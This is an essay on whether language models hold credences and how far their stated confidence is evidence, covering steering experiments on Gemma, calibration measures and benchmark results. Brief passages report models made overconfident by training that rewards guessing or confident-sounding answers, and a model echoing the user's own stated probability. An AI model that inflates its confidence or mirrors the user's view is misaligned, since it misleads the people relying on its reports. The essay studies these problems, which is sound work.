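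Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against existing theories of mental representation. One of their main cases is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using probes, researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

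According to Millière and Buckner, many theories of representation require that an internal state carry information about something and that the system use that information to produce its behaviour. A probe can test only the first condition. To test the second, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be capable of being wrong, which requires some account of what the state is supposed to track. For a language model, training that rewards factual accuracy might provide that account.

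They also summarise Herrmann and Levinstein's (2024) four conditions for a belief-like state. It should track the truth, be logically consistent with the model's other such states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that current methods do not meet this standard. David Chalmers (2025) suggests looking instead for "generalized propositional attitudes", which would resemble human beliefs without needing all their features. On this approach, a model might have something that functioned in some ways like a credence.

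### How one model produces its stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues looked for the internal source of stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B, a larger model in the same family. They all work at Google DeepMind, which leads Gemma's development.

The researchers had the model answer trivia questions, then showed it each question with its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence grades, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without explaining its reasoning. They wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence only when it has to state it, or computes it by the end of the answer and retrieves it later.

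The two places in the text that matter here are the line break straight after the answer and the colon after which the model must write its grade. A model of this kind can use only earlier tokens, so its internal state at the line break cannot reflect the later request for a grade. If changing that state changes the grade, the state already contained something relevant to confidence.

The researchers took the 25 questions on which the model had stated the highest confidence and the 25 on which it had stated the lowest, all from questions it had answered correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. They subtracted the model's average internal state on the low-confidence group from its average on the high-confidence group to get a direction, then steered the model by adding or subtracting that direction as it processed other questions. At the line break, adding the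 direction raised the model's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered that confidence. This effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 layers. When they steered at the final colon instead, the effect was strongest at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

Next they replaced the tokens of the answer with an average over other answers, so that the model could not assess the answer it had given. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest grade. Patching the original state back in at the line break alone, at layer 25, reversed about 24% of the drop. Doing the same at the next token reversed none of it.

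They also noised the state at the line break by replacing it with its average over other questions, and left the rest of the text alone. This partly disrupted the grades, and so did noising the state at the final colon.

The model's state at the line break might hold only information about the answer. To check, the researchers copied this state from one question to another. Copying it from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the grade, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, which suggests that the state carries confidence as well as information about the answer.

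Finally, they **blocked attention** between tokens, so that one token could not draw on information from another. For this they used a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. The table gives the approximate share of trials in which the number changed.

| Link that the researchers cut | Trials with a changed number |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the token after the line break (control) | 10% |
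| Final colon to the question and answer | 10% |
| Final colon to the line break | 21% |
| Line break to the answer | 20% |

Cutting the link from the line break to the answer had an effect at earlier layers than cutting the link from the colon to the line break. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model gathers and stores the information at the line break, then retrieves it at the colon.

Information about the answer can also reach the grade by routes other than the line break. With the longer prompt, cutting the link from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between. The grade changed in 70% of trials when the researchers stopped all later tokens from drawing on the answer, and in 40% when they let only the line break draw on it. They describe storage and retrieval as the main mechanism in the cases they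 studied, but allow that there may be others.

There is also some doubt about their claim that the model forms its confidence while producing the answer, because in these experiments it was reading back an answer it had given earlier. The researchers argue that its internal states are the same in both cases because they depend only on the preceding text, but that text differed. In the first round, the instructions about confidence came before the question, while in the second, the prompt opened by telling the model that it would see an answer it had already given, which might by itself invite an assessment. The grades from the two rounds had a correlation of only 0.63.

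The researchers then asked what the stored information consists of. Six summaries of the token probabilities in the answer, such as the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The internal state at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering the model just before it began its answer had no effect on its stated confidence. So the stated confidence doesn't simply reflect how fluently the model produced the answer.

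This extra 38% is variation in the model's stated confidence, and some of it may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model assesses how well the answer fits the question, and they acknowledge that such a self-assessment can be biased. The variation might also reflect the subject of the question or how familiar a name is.

They found a similar pattern on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from another developer. In Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, replacing the state at the line break had no effect, apparently because the reasoning text contained the same information. They did not test whether telling a model to sound certain or uncertain changes the stored state or only the words.

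These results help explain what the model might be reporting. A state that exists before the model is asked for a grade carries information about confidence, and changing that state changes the grade. This partly meets Millière and Buckner's two conditions, but it doesn't establish whether the state tracks the truth of the answer.

Another 2026 paper bears on that question. Cacioli reports that Miao and Ungar found that models encode calibration and stated confidence as separate signals, in directions at right angles to each other. Moving a model's internal state along one direction would leave its position along the other unchanged. Cacioli takes this and similar findings to mean that the model has useful information about its own accuracy, but its stated confidence does not convey that information.

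The two findings are compatible. The line break could hold the assessment that the model later states, while a better guide to the model's accuracy lies elsewhere. Directions at right angles can still carry related information. On a graph of people's heights and weights, the axes are at right angles, yet taller people tend to weigh more. Because the directions are at right angles, a researcher can adjust one signal without directly adjusting the other. To find out whether the signals usually rise and fall together, she has to compare their values over many questions.

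### Does confidence affect what a model does?

A person's bets can reveal her credences. The closest test for a language model is whether its confidence influences its decision to answer a question or decline. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

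In the first phase the models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded each model's stated confidence and the token probability of the chosen option, which they adjusted using a separate set of questions. In the second phase they added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. The adjusted token probability predicted which ones far better than the difficulty of the question, its wording or how easily one could look up the answer. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when this probability was about 77%.

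The third phase tested whether confidence causally affects abstention in Gemma. The researchers built a direction in the model's internal states from questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and questions where it barely did. Shifting the internal states one way along this direction brought the abstention rate to 66.5%, and shifting them the other way brought it down to 7.0%. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model uses its confidence.

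The effect is impressively large, but the first figure is less informative than it looks. In this set-up, Gemma's "confidence in abstaining" is the probability of the token for the fifth option, and the program always picks the most probable token. So shifting enough probability from the fifth option to the others makes the model answer by definition. The researchers found a direction that controls abstention, but it is harder to establish that the direction represents confidence that an answer is correct, since they built it partly from the model's tendency to abstain.

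In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o did not follow the rule exactly. When the token-based measure of confidence was 80%, GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers reworded the instructions.

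Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for the token-based measure. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Kumaran and colleagues infer that both draw on a richer internal state, and they could predict each measure from Gemma's state just before its answer. But that result meets only the information condition. In the other study, steering Gemma just before its answer did not change its stated confidence, although the questions in that study had no answer options.

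So stated confidence is linked to behaviour, as a credence should be. The evidence for this link is correlational, because the steering in the third phase used a direction based on token probabilities.

### Do a model's updates fit Bayes' theorem?

Credences should also change in the right way when new evidence arrives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) tests this using token probabilities. In one example, a text about literature continues with "My favourite author is", and the model gives probabilities to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare". The researchers then add the evidence that the speaker prefers reading social observers, and see how the two probabilities change.

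By Bayes' theorem, the evidence should multiply the model's odds on Austen over Shakespeare by a likelihood ratio, just as the neighbour's report multiplied the odds on rain. The researchers also got this ratio from the model, by giving it each author first and measuring the probability it then assigned to the evidence. The model's own probabilities therefore determine how much its odds should change. The researchers compared this change with the actual change, both in log odds, in 6,460 cases covering ten subjects.

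For a perfectly Bayesian model, the actual changes would have a correlation of 1 with the expected ones, and a plot of actual against expected changes would have a slope of 1. Among the models in their main table, the correlation ranged from 0.477 for the smallest version of GPT-2, with 0.14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to 0.743 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with almost 15 billion. Larger models did better, with a correlation of 0.906 between the score and the logarithm of model size.

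All the models changed their odds too little. The best slope was 0.482, which means that evidence that should multiply the odds by 9 typically multiplies them by about 3. Imran and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect it is related to how improbable the evidence sentences were. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope. In the best case, the actual change went in the same direction as the expected one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

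A high correlation is a fairly lenient standard, because a model that made exactly half of every required change in its log odds would still have a correlation of 1. In an earlier study, Fluri and colleagues (2023) measured errors instead of correlations and found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to the more capable GPT-4.

The problem of getting from tokens to propositions also affects this test. The probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is" concerns what a writer would say next, and the model may not have a belief about any particular person's taste. Imran and colleagues call token probabilities a proxy for credences. They tested only models without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and none with more than about 15 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They did not ask any model to state its confidence. So the results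 suggest that token probabilities become more coherent as models grow, but provide little evidence about whether stated confidence does.

### Does the evidence require a credence?

Someone who wants to know whether the model's answer is right may not need to settle any of this. A thermometer has no beliefs, but its reading is evidence about the temperature. Goldstein and Levinstein mention thermometers as a standard example of things that carry information, along with smoke, which indicates fire.

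Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is true only if, given the state and certain background conditions, it is sure to be true. Others require only that the state make it more probable. By this weaker standard, a model's "90%" carries the information that its answer is right if the model writes "90%" more often when its answer is right than when it is wrong. This test, which also applies to the neighbour with the aching knee, doesn't depend on what the model believes. Keeling and Street's doubts therefore count against calling the number a credence, but not against using it as evidence.

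A real credence would still be more useful, partly because it would come with other credences that fit it. If the woman in the match example is coherent, a listener can work out her credence of 0.73 in cancellation from her credence in rain and her two conditional credences. A model might state the same three numbers and then put cancellation at 40%. Each number could still be evidence, but the listener could not derive one from the others, and would need a separate record of how reliable the model is on each kind of question.

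Coherence comes in degrees, and people can have credences without being fully coherent. But if the probabilities a person stated hardly constrained one another, there would be little reason to think that those probabilities expressed a single view of the world.

If a stated confidence reports a credence, that might also give us grounds for trusting it on questions that nobody has tested. Suppose a historian's confidence has matched her accuracy on questions about France. If that confidence comes from weighing what she has read, we can expect it to be a fair guide on a new question about France, and expect her to be less sure about a country she has never studied. Merely having credences would not be enough, because an astrologer's credences, even if coherent, don't respond to the right evidence.

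Something other than a credence could also justify trusting a model's stated confidence where nobody has checked it. We trust a thermometer at a temperature where nobody has checked it because we know that the liquid inside expands steadily with heat. From what we know about the liquid, we can also predict where the thermometer will fail, such as when the liquid freezes. A good enough account of how a model arrives at its stated confidence could likewise justify trusting it and let us predict where it will fail, without mentioning belief.

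The experiments on Gemma show where the model stores its assessment and how it retrieves it, but they do not yet show which features of the question and answer determine that assessment. If familiar names raised the model's confidence, for example, its stated confidence might be reliable on ordinary trivia but misleading on a question that pairs a famous name with an unexpected answer.

Millière and Buckner describe a case in which a signal failed in a similar way. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the original statements. They had apparently relied on a feature that correlated with truth in the original set, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

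## How much does a model's stated confidence say about the world?

A researcher can test how informative a model's "90%" is by asking the model many questions with known answers, having it state the probability that each of its answers is right, and comparing these probabilities with the results. Here E is the proposition "this answer is right", and the report is the probability the model states.

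### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% are right, and likewise for every other figure. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers sort its answers into bands by stated confidence. They compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers in it that are right, and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum of (nb/N) × |average confidence in band b − share right in band b|, over all bands b.

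Here nb is the number of answers in band b and N is the total number of answers.

For example, if a model writes "90%" on 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and "60%" on 40 answers, of which 24 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 for the first group and zero for the second. Weighting the gaps by each group's share of the 100 answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

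*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a root-mean-square version, which some benchmarks use. This version squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. It gives 0.116 in the example, so figures from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the example scores 0.58.

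A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it is right 70% of the time and always writes "70%", it has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. If it writes "20%" on every right answer and "10%" on every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 but its calibration is very poor.

### Is calibration a kind of reflection?

Let D give the actual frequencies in some population of questions. If a model is calibrated on that population, then

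D(the answer is right | the model writes q) = q.

This has the same form as deference to an expert, P(E | she reports q) = q, except that D replaces the listener's credences. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) prove that, for outcomes with two values, such as right and wrong, a predictor is calibrated on a distribution if and only if that distribution satisfies a version of reflection towards the predictor's predictions. They suggest the slogan, which they call debatable, that nature "trusts" a calibrated predictor, but add that the people who receive its predictions need not trust it.

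The frequencies in D describe a population of questions. A reader may not know them, and even if she does, her own question may differ from the others in ways that matter. Suppose a model writes "80%" on 100 history answers and 100 chemistry answers, and 90 of the history answers and 70 of the chemistry answers are right. Its "80%" is calibrated over the 200 answers, because 160 of them are right. But a reader who knows this record and sees "80%" on a chemistry answer should have a credence of 0.7 that the answer is right.

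So calibration gives her a reason to adopt the model's figure only if she believes the model is calibrated, regards her question as typical of the population, and has no further evidence about the answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* makes the related point that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the confidence measure.

### Converting a stated confidence into evidence

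A calibrated figure can also be useless. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions of a certain kind, and the reader knows this. Once she has seen its answer, and before she sees its confidence, her odds that the answer is right are 4 to 1. If the model is calibrated, the likelihood ratio of its stated confidence is the stated odds divided by these starting odds:

- "80%" has a ratio of 4/4 = 1.
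- "95%" has a ratio of 19/4 = 4.75.
- "60%" has a ratio of 1.5/4 = 0.375.

The "80%" adds nothing, because she already knew that the source is right that often. She may still have learned a great deal from the answer itself, since the source is usually right. The "95%" is further evidence for the answer, and the "60%" is evidence against it, even though 60% is above one half.

A reader with independent evidence of her own should multiply her odds by this ratio instead of adopting the model's figure.

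Most models are not calibrated, so the reader has to interpret their stated confidence using a record of their past answers. The next table gives invented counts for 1,000 answers, 700 of them right.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 665 | 240 | 1.19 | 73.5% |
| Below 90% | 35 | 60 | 0.25 | 36.8% |

The model writes "90% or more" on 665/700 = 95% of its right answers and on 240/300 = 80% of its wrong ones. Seeing that statement should therefore multiply her odds that an answer is right by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Her odds go from 7/3 to 2.77, so her confidence should rise only from 70% to 73.5%. If she adopted the model's stated confidence as her own, her odds would be 9 to 1 or higher.

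A figure below 90% changes her confidence much more, lowering it from 70% to 37%, but the model gives such a figure on only 95 of the 1,000 answers.

With such a record, she can correct poor calibration. If she reads "90% or more" as 73.5% and "below 90%" as 37%, her figures are calibrated on these questions. She can't correct poor discrimination this way, because if a model gives its right and wrong answers the same figure, translating that figure won't separate them.

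A model's stated confidence is also more useful for some decisions than for others. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right, and that a calibrated model writes "100%" on 40 of them and "50%" on the other 60. A user who acts only on answers that are at least 90% likely to be right would act on none without these figures and on 40 with them. A user who acts on any answer that is more than 30% likely to be right would act on all 100 either way. Similarly, Derr and colleagues prove that a calibrated forecast can leave two decision-makers with different losses even if the forecasting task is equally hard for both.

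### Results on factual questions

Gemma 3 27B, the model whose internal states Kumaran and colleagues studied, had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 when it graded its own answers to trivia questions. A model that used only a high grade and a low one would have the same AUROC if it gave the high grade to 80% of its right answers and 38% of its wrong ones. The high grade would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which would raise a reader's confidence that an answer was right from 70% to 83%.

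Smaller models do much worse. Cacioli reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of their answers when a prompt simply asks for a percentage. Gemma 3 4B did so on 97.7% of trivia answers, although only 57.2% of its answers were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on the probabilities of its first answer token and up to 0.837 for a probe of its internal states.

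ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison for larger models in *ConfidenceBench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions require imagining a physical situation, such as where a marble ends up when somebody turns a mug over. A quarter are exact calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest ask about things that are close to unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a probability with each answer.

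Their main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect a score of 0.1875.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as confidence, so it is hard to interpret by itself. A useful comparison is the score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If a is the share of its answers that are right, that score is a × (1 − a). The last column of the table gives this score, calculated from the published accuracies.

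| Source of answers | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
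| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got more answers right, while Claude Opus 4.6's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have scored as well by stating 69% confidence on every question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have scored far better by stating the same confidence on every question.

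Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was slightly worse, 0.121, at high effort.

These results are encouraging, but part of the discrimination probably comes from the mixture of questions. The models usually wrote about 25% on the unknowable questions, and nearly all the models were accurate and confident on the calculations. A model can therefore score well by telling a question about a kiosk from a question about a square root, which a reader can do for herself. She needs to know whether a calculation marked "90%" is more likely to be correct than one marked "70%", and she can't tell this from the overall scores.

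The human result is also a loose standard. It comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question.

### Results on reasoning tasks

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) tests models on longer chains of reasoning. Sánchez wrote 41 questions about an invented set of finance and insurance documents. A question may require a model to find the rule in force on a certain date, then a limit in that rule, then a figure in a monthly report. In the "clean" condition, the model had only the documents that contained the answer. In the "buried" condition, it had the whole set. Each model answered each question three times in each condition.

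Sánchez gives detailed figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose stated confidence varied least among the six models he tested, and Anthropic's Fable 5, whose stated confidence separated answers best. The counts below are for the clean condition and are calculated from the shares he reports.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100% | 102 | 21 | 1 |
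| Fable 5 | 90–100% | 92 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Fable 5 | 80–89% | 13 | 7 | 0.22 |
| Fable 5 | Below 80% | 5 | 1 | 0.59 |

GPT-5.6 Sol put all 123 answers in the top confidence band, so an answer's being in that band is no evidence that it is correct. The reader's confidence in the answer should stay at 83%, the model's overall accuracy. With Fable 5, her confidence should rise from 89% to 95% when an answer is in the top band. If the model writes "85%", her confidence should fall from 89% to 65%, because Fable 5 usually writes a higher figure and a lower one is evidence that the answer is wrong.

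In the buried condition, GPT-5.6 Sol stated less than 90% confidence in five answers, and only one of them was right. The ratio for its top band was about 1.2, and the ratio for Fable 5's top band fell slightly, to 1.9.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The study used only forty-one questions, and three attempts at the same question are not independent. Sánchez, the only author, works for a company, Toryx. His automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong, for example when a model wrote a date in a different format. Under the original grading, the six models stated confidence of 80% or more on 72% of their wrong answers in the buried condition. Under a provisional regrading, the share was about 50%.

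Regrading would make GPT-5.6 Sol look less overconfident, but it would not change the ratio of 1 in the clean condition, because all the answers are in the same band under any grading. The exact figures within the band may still carry some information. For example, the model may have written "99%" more often on right answers and "95%" more often on wrong ones.

In the same study, calibration depended on the questions. In a separate quiz on reading charts, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and got 97.1% of the answers right. On the documents in the clean condition, it stated 98.5% and got 82.9% right. Its stated confidence was nearly the same in both tests, and someone who had seen only the quiz would have thought it almost perfectly calibrated. Fable 5 was underconfident on the charts, where it stated an average confidence of 89.3% and got 97.1% right.

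Results on proofs are also mixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds none of its models well calibrated, but considers three respectable: GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, with average errors of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5, with 0.13. At the highest level of confidence, the error was only 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. So GPT-5.2 was almost always right when it was almost certain. A reader would also need its overall accuracy on the same task to calculate a likelihood ratio, because a model's near-certainty is little extra evidence if the model is nearly always right anyway.

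Calibration errors are much larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that models state their confidence with each answer and that the benchmark uses root-mean-square calibration error. At first, every model had an accuracy below 10% and an error above 80%. By February 2026, according to an encyclopedia article also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 45.9% accuracy with an error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% accuracy with an error of 46%.

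On ConfidenceBench, these two models had errors of 0.086 and 0.069. The different formulas cannot account for a gap this large, but the choice of questions explains some of it. The organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. This can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If the organisers keep only the 100 it got wrong, its accuracy on those questions is 0%, even though it stated 90% confidence on each.

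The organisers did not use the February 2026 models as a filter, but different models often fail on the same questions. Sánchez found that errors were positively correlated across his six models, though the strength of the correlation depended on the grading. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the error. According to the encyclopedia article, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

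So a reader can't apply a calibration figure from one set of questions to another without some reason to think that the sets are alike. Nor can she always apply it to the same questions under different conditions. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a version of Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 of its samples. When they added misleading material to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. They measured confidence by agreement among samples, but a record of stated confidence has the same limitation.

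### Forecasts of unsettled events

When a model forecasts whether a bill will pass by December, its stated probability is for the event itself rather than for the correctness of an answer. The starting odds in the conversion are then the odds of the event before the forecast. If few bills pass, a calibrated "50%" is strong evidence that this one will, just as the forecaster's "50%" is strong evidence of rain in the city where it seldom rains.

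Forecasts are useful for testing because no training text can contain the result of an event that has not yet happened. But researchers have to wait for the results, and by then newer models have usually replaced the ones they tested.

Researchers normally compare a model's Brier score, where lower is better, with that of human forecasters on the same questions. Always stating 50% gives a score of 0.25. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched for news articles before making its forecast. It scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on forecasting platforms. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) also found that expert forecasters did better than the best model tested. Both comparisons used models several generations old, so they are poor evidence of how today's models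 would do against people.

Even a model that equalled the human forecasters might add nothing to their forecasts. If it simply repeated a betting market's price of 70%, its forecast would be exactly as good as the market's. But for a reader who had already seen the price, the likelihood ratio of the model's "70%" would be 1, as it was for the columnists who had all read the same poll. To test whether the model adds anything, we have to look at the cases where it disagrees with the market and check whether outcomes tend to differ from the market's forecasts in the same direction as the model's forecasts do.

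### How training shapes the number

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common ways of grading models reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model gains a quarter of a point on average by picking at random from four options. Training on such grades favours answering every question. Sánchez's tests gave no credit for declining, and none of the models declined.

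The proposed remedy is to subtract points for mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model with probability p of being right should answer only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so the expected score for answering is p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

This changes when a model should answer, but it doesn't score the percentage the model writes beside the answer. If no part of training compares that percentage with whether the answer was correct, nothing pushes it towards accuracy.

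Preference training, in which developers adjust a model to give answers that people rate highly, may worsen calibration. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites the technical report on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which found that the model was less well calibrated after such training. That comparison used token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how the training affects stated confidence. Cacioli reports that Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of models with preference training can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though it is still too high if the prompt simply asks for it.

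One possible explanation is that people prefer answers that sound sure. How much harm this does depends on whether the model still gives different figures when its confidence would have differed. Suppose training leads a model to write "95%" where it would have written "80%", and "85%" where it would have written "60%". A reader with a record of how often the model is right at each figure can correct for the change. If the model writes "99%" in both cases, the reader can't use the figure to tell them apart, and the likelihood ratio that the difference provided is lost.

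Developers can instead train on the stated number directly, using a proper scoring rule. This is a rule under which the best expected score comes from stating the probability that one's evidence supports. The Brier score is an example. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, its expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is smallest when q = p. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 95% gives about 0.27. The rule also rewards discrimination, because a model that can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right gets a better average score by stating different confidences for them than by stating its overall accuracy every time. Cacioli mentions one training method of this type, ConfTuner, which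 Li and colleagues introduced in 2025.

Cacioli used a different method. He had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then used the number of right answers to set confidence targets for training, from 5% for a question it never got right to 95% for one it always did. To avoid teaching the model false answers, he first kept only the questions on which its most frequent answer was right, which removed nearly all the low targets. The model learned to state high confidence on every question, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

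He then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. When he assigned the targets to questions at random, the AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement did not come merely from practice in writing percentages.

After this training, the model almost always wrote "95%" or "5%". Of the answers marked 95%, 77.1% were right, and of those marked 5%, 22.3% were right. Both figures are too extreme, and the calibration error is about 0.18. A stated 95% still has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, higher than that of Fable 5's top band on the documents. A reader who knew this record could treat the two figures as 77% and 22%.

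The improvement came with a drop in the share of right answers, from 57.2% to 49.7%. It is also less certain than a planned result would be, because Cacioli had registered the first version of the experiment in advance but made the change after seeing why it had failed. He says the result needs replication. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that he had not used in training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

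### What readers think the model knows

All these figures depend on somebody recording what the model writes and converting it correctly, but most users see an answer with an explanation and form an impression. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared those impressions with the models' internal confidence on multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

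They measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence in them. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. People who saw the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People treated length as evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1, when the ratio was about 1.

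The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, using more doubtful language where that confidence was low, and both gaps narrowed. Readers could use information about the model's uncertainty, but the default explanations did not include it.

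## When does screening off hold for a model's report?

People often ask a model about one thing because they care about another. Suppose the woman in the match example wants to know whether the organisers will cancel the match, so on Friday she asks a chatbot how likely it is to rain on Saturday. It writes "90%". Call this report M. Like the voter in Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, she can use the report to set her credence in rain and then use Jeffrey's rule to update her credence in cancellation only if rain and no rain screen off M from cancellation.

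This is plausible if the model relied only on the usual weather in her town. But if it searched the web and found a storm warning, she again needs a finer partition, because the organisers respond to warnings as well as to rain. She can ask the model which pages it used and read them herself.

Screening off also tends to fail when A is about the model. Suppose a company uses a model to decide on refunds, and a manager wants to know whether it will keep to a decision when the customer objects. Knowing that the decision is right would not settle this. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that a model's reported confidence is a better guide to its commitment than to its accuracy, so the manager would still have a reason to look at the stated confidence.

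The woman also needs the right credence in rain before she can apply Jeffrey's rule. If she multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio for M, she assumes that M and the evidence she has already used are independent given the weather.

### Echo

Suppose the woman is 70% sure of rain and says so in her question, and the model answers "70%". If she treats the answer as an independent opinion from a source that started at 50%, she multiplies her odds of 7/3 by the model's odds of 7/3 and gets 49/9, or a credence of 84.5%. But if the model would have answered "70%" after her message whether or not it was going to rain, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 70%.

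She may not know whether the model copied her. Suppose that when it does not copy, it writes "70%" before 14% of wet days and 6% of dry ones, a ratio of 7/3. If there is one chance in ten that it copies, the ratio is

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.14) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06) = 1.47,

and her credence rises only to 77%. If there is an even chance, it rises to 71.5%. A small chance of copying matters so much because the two figures would seldom match exactly by accident.

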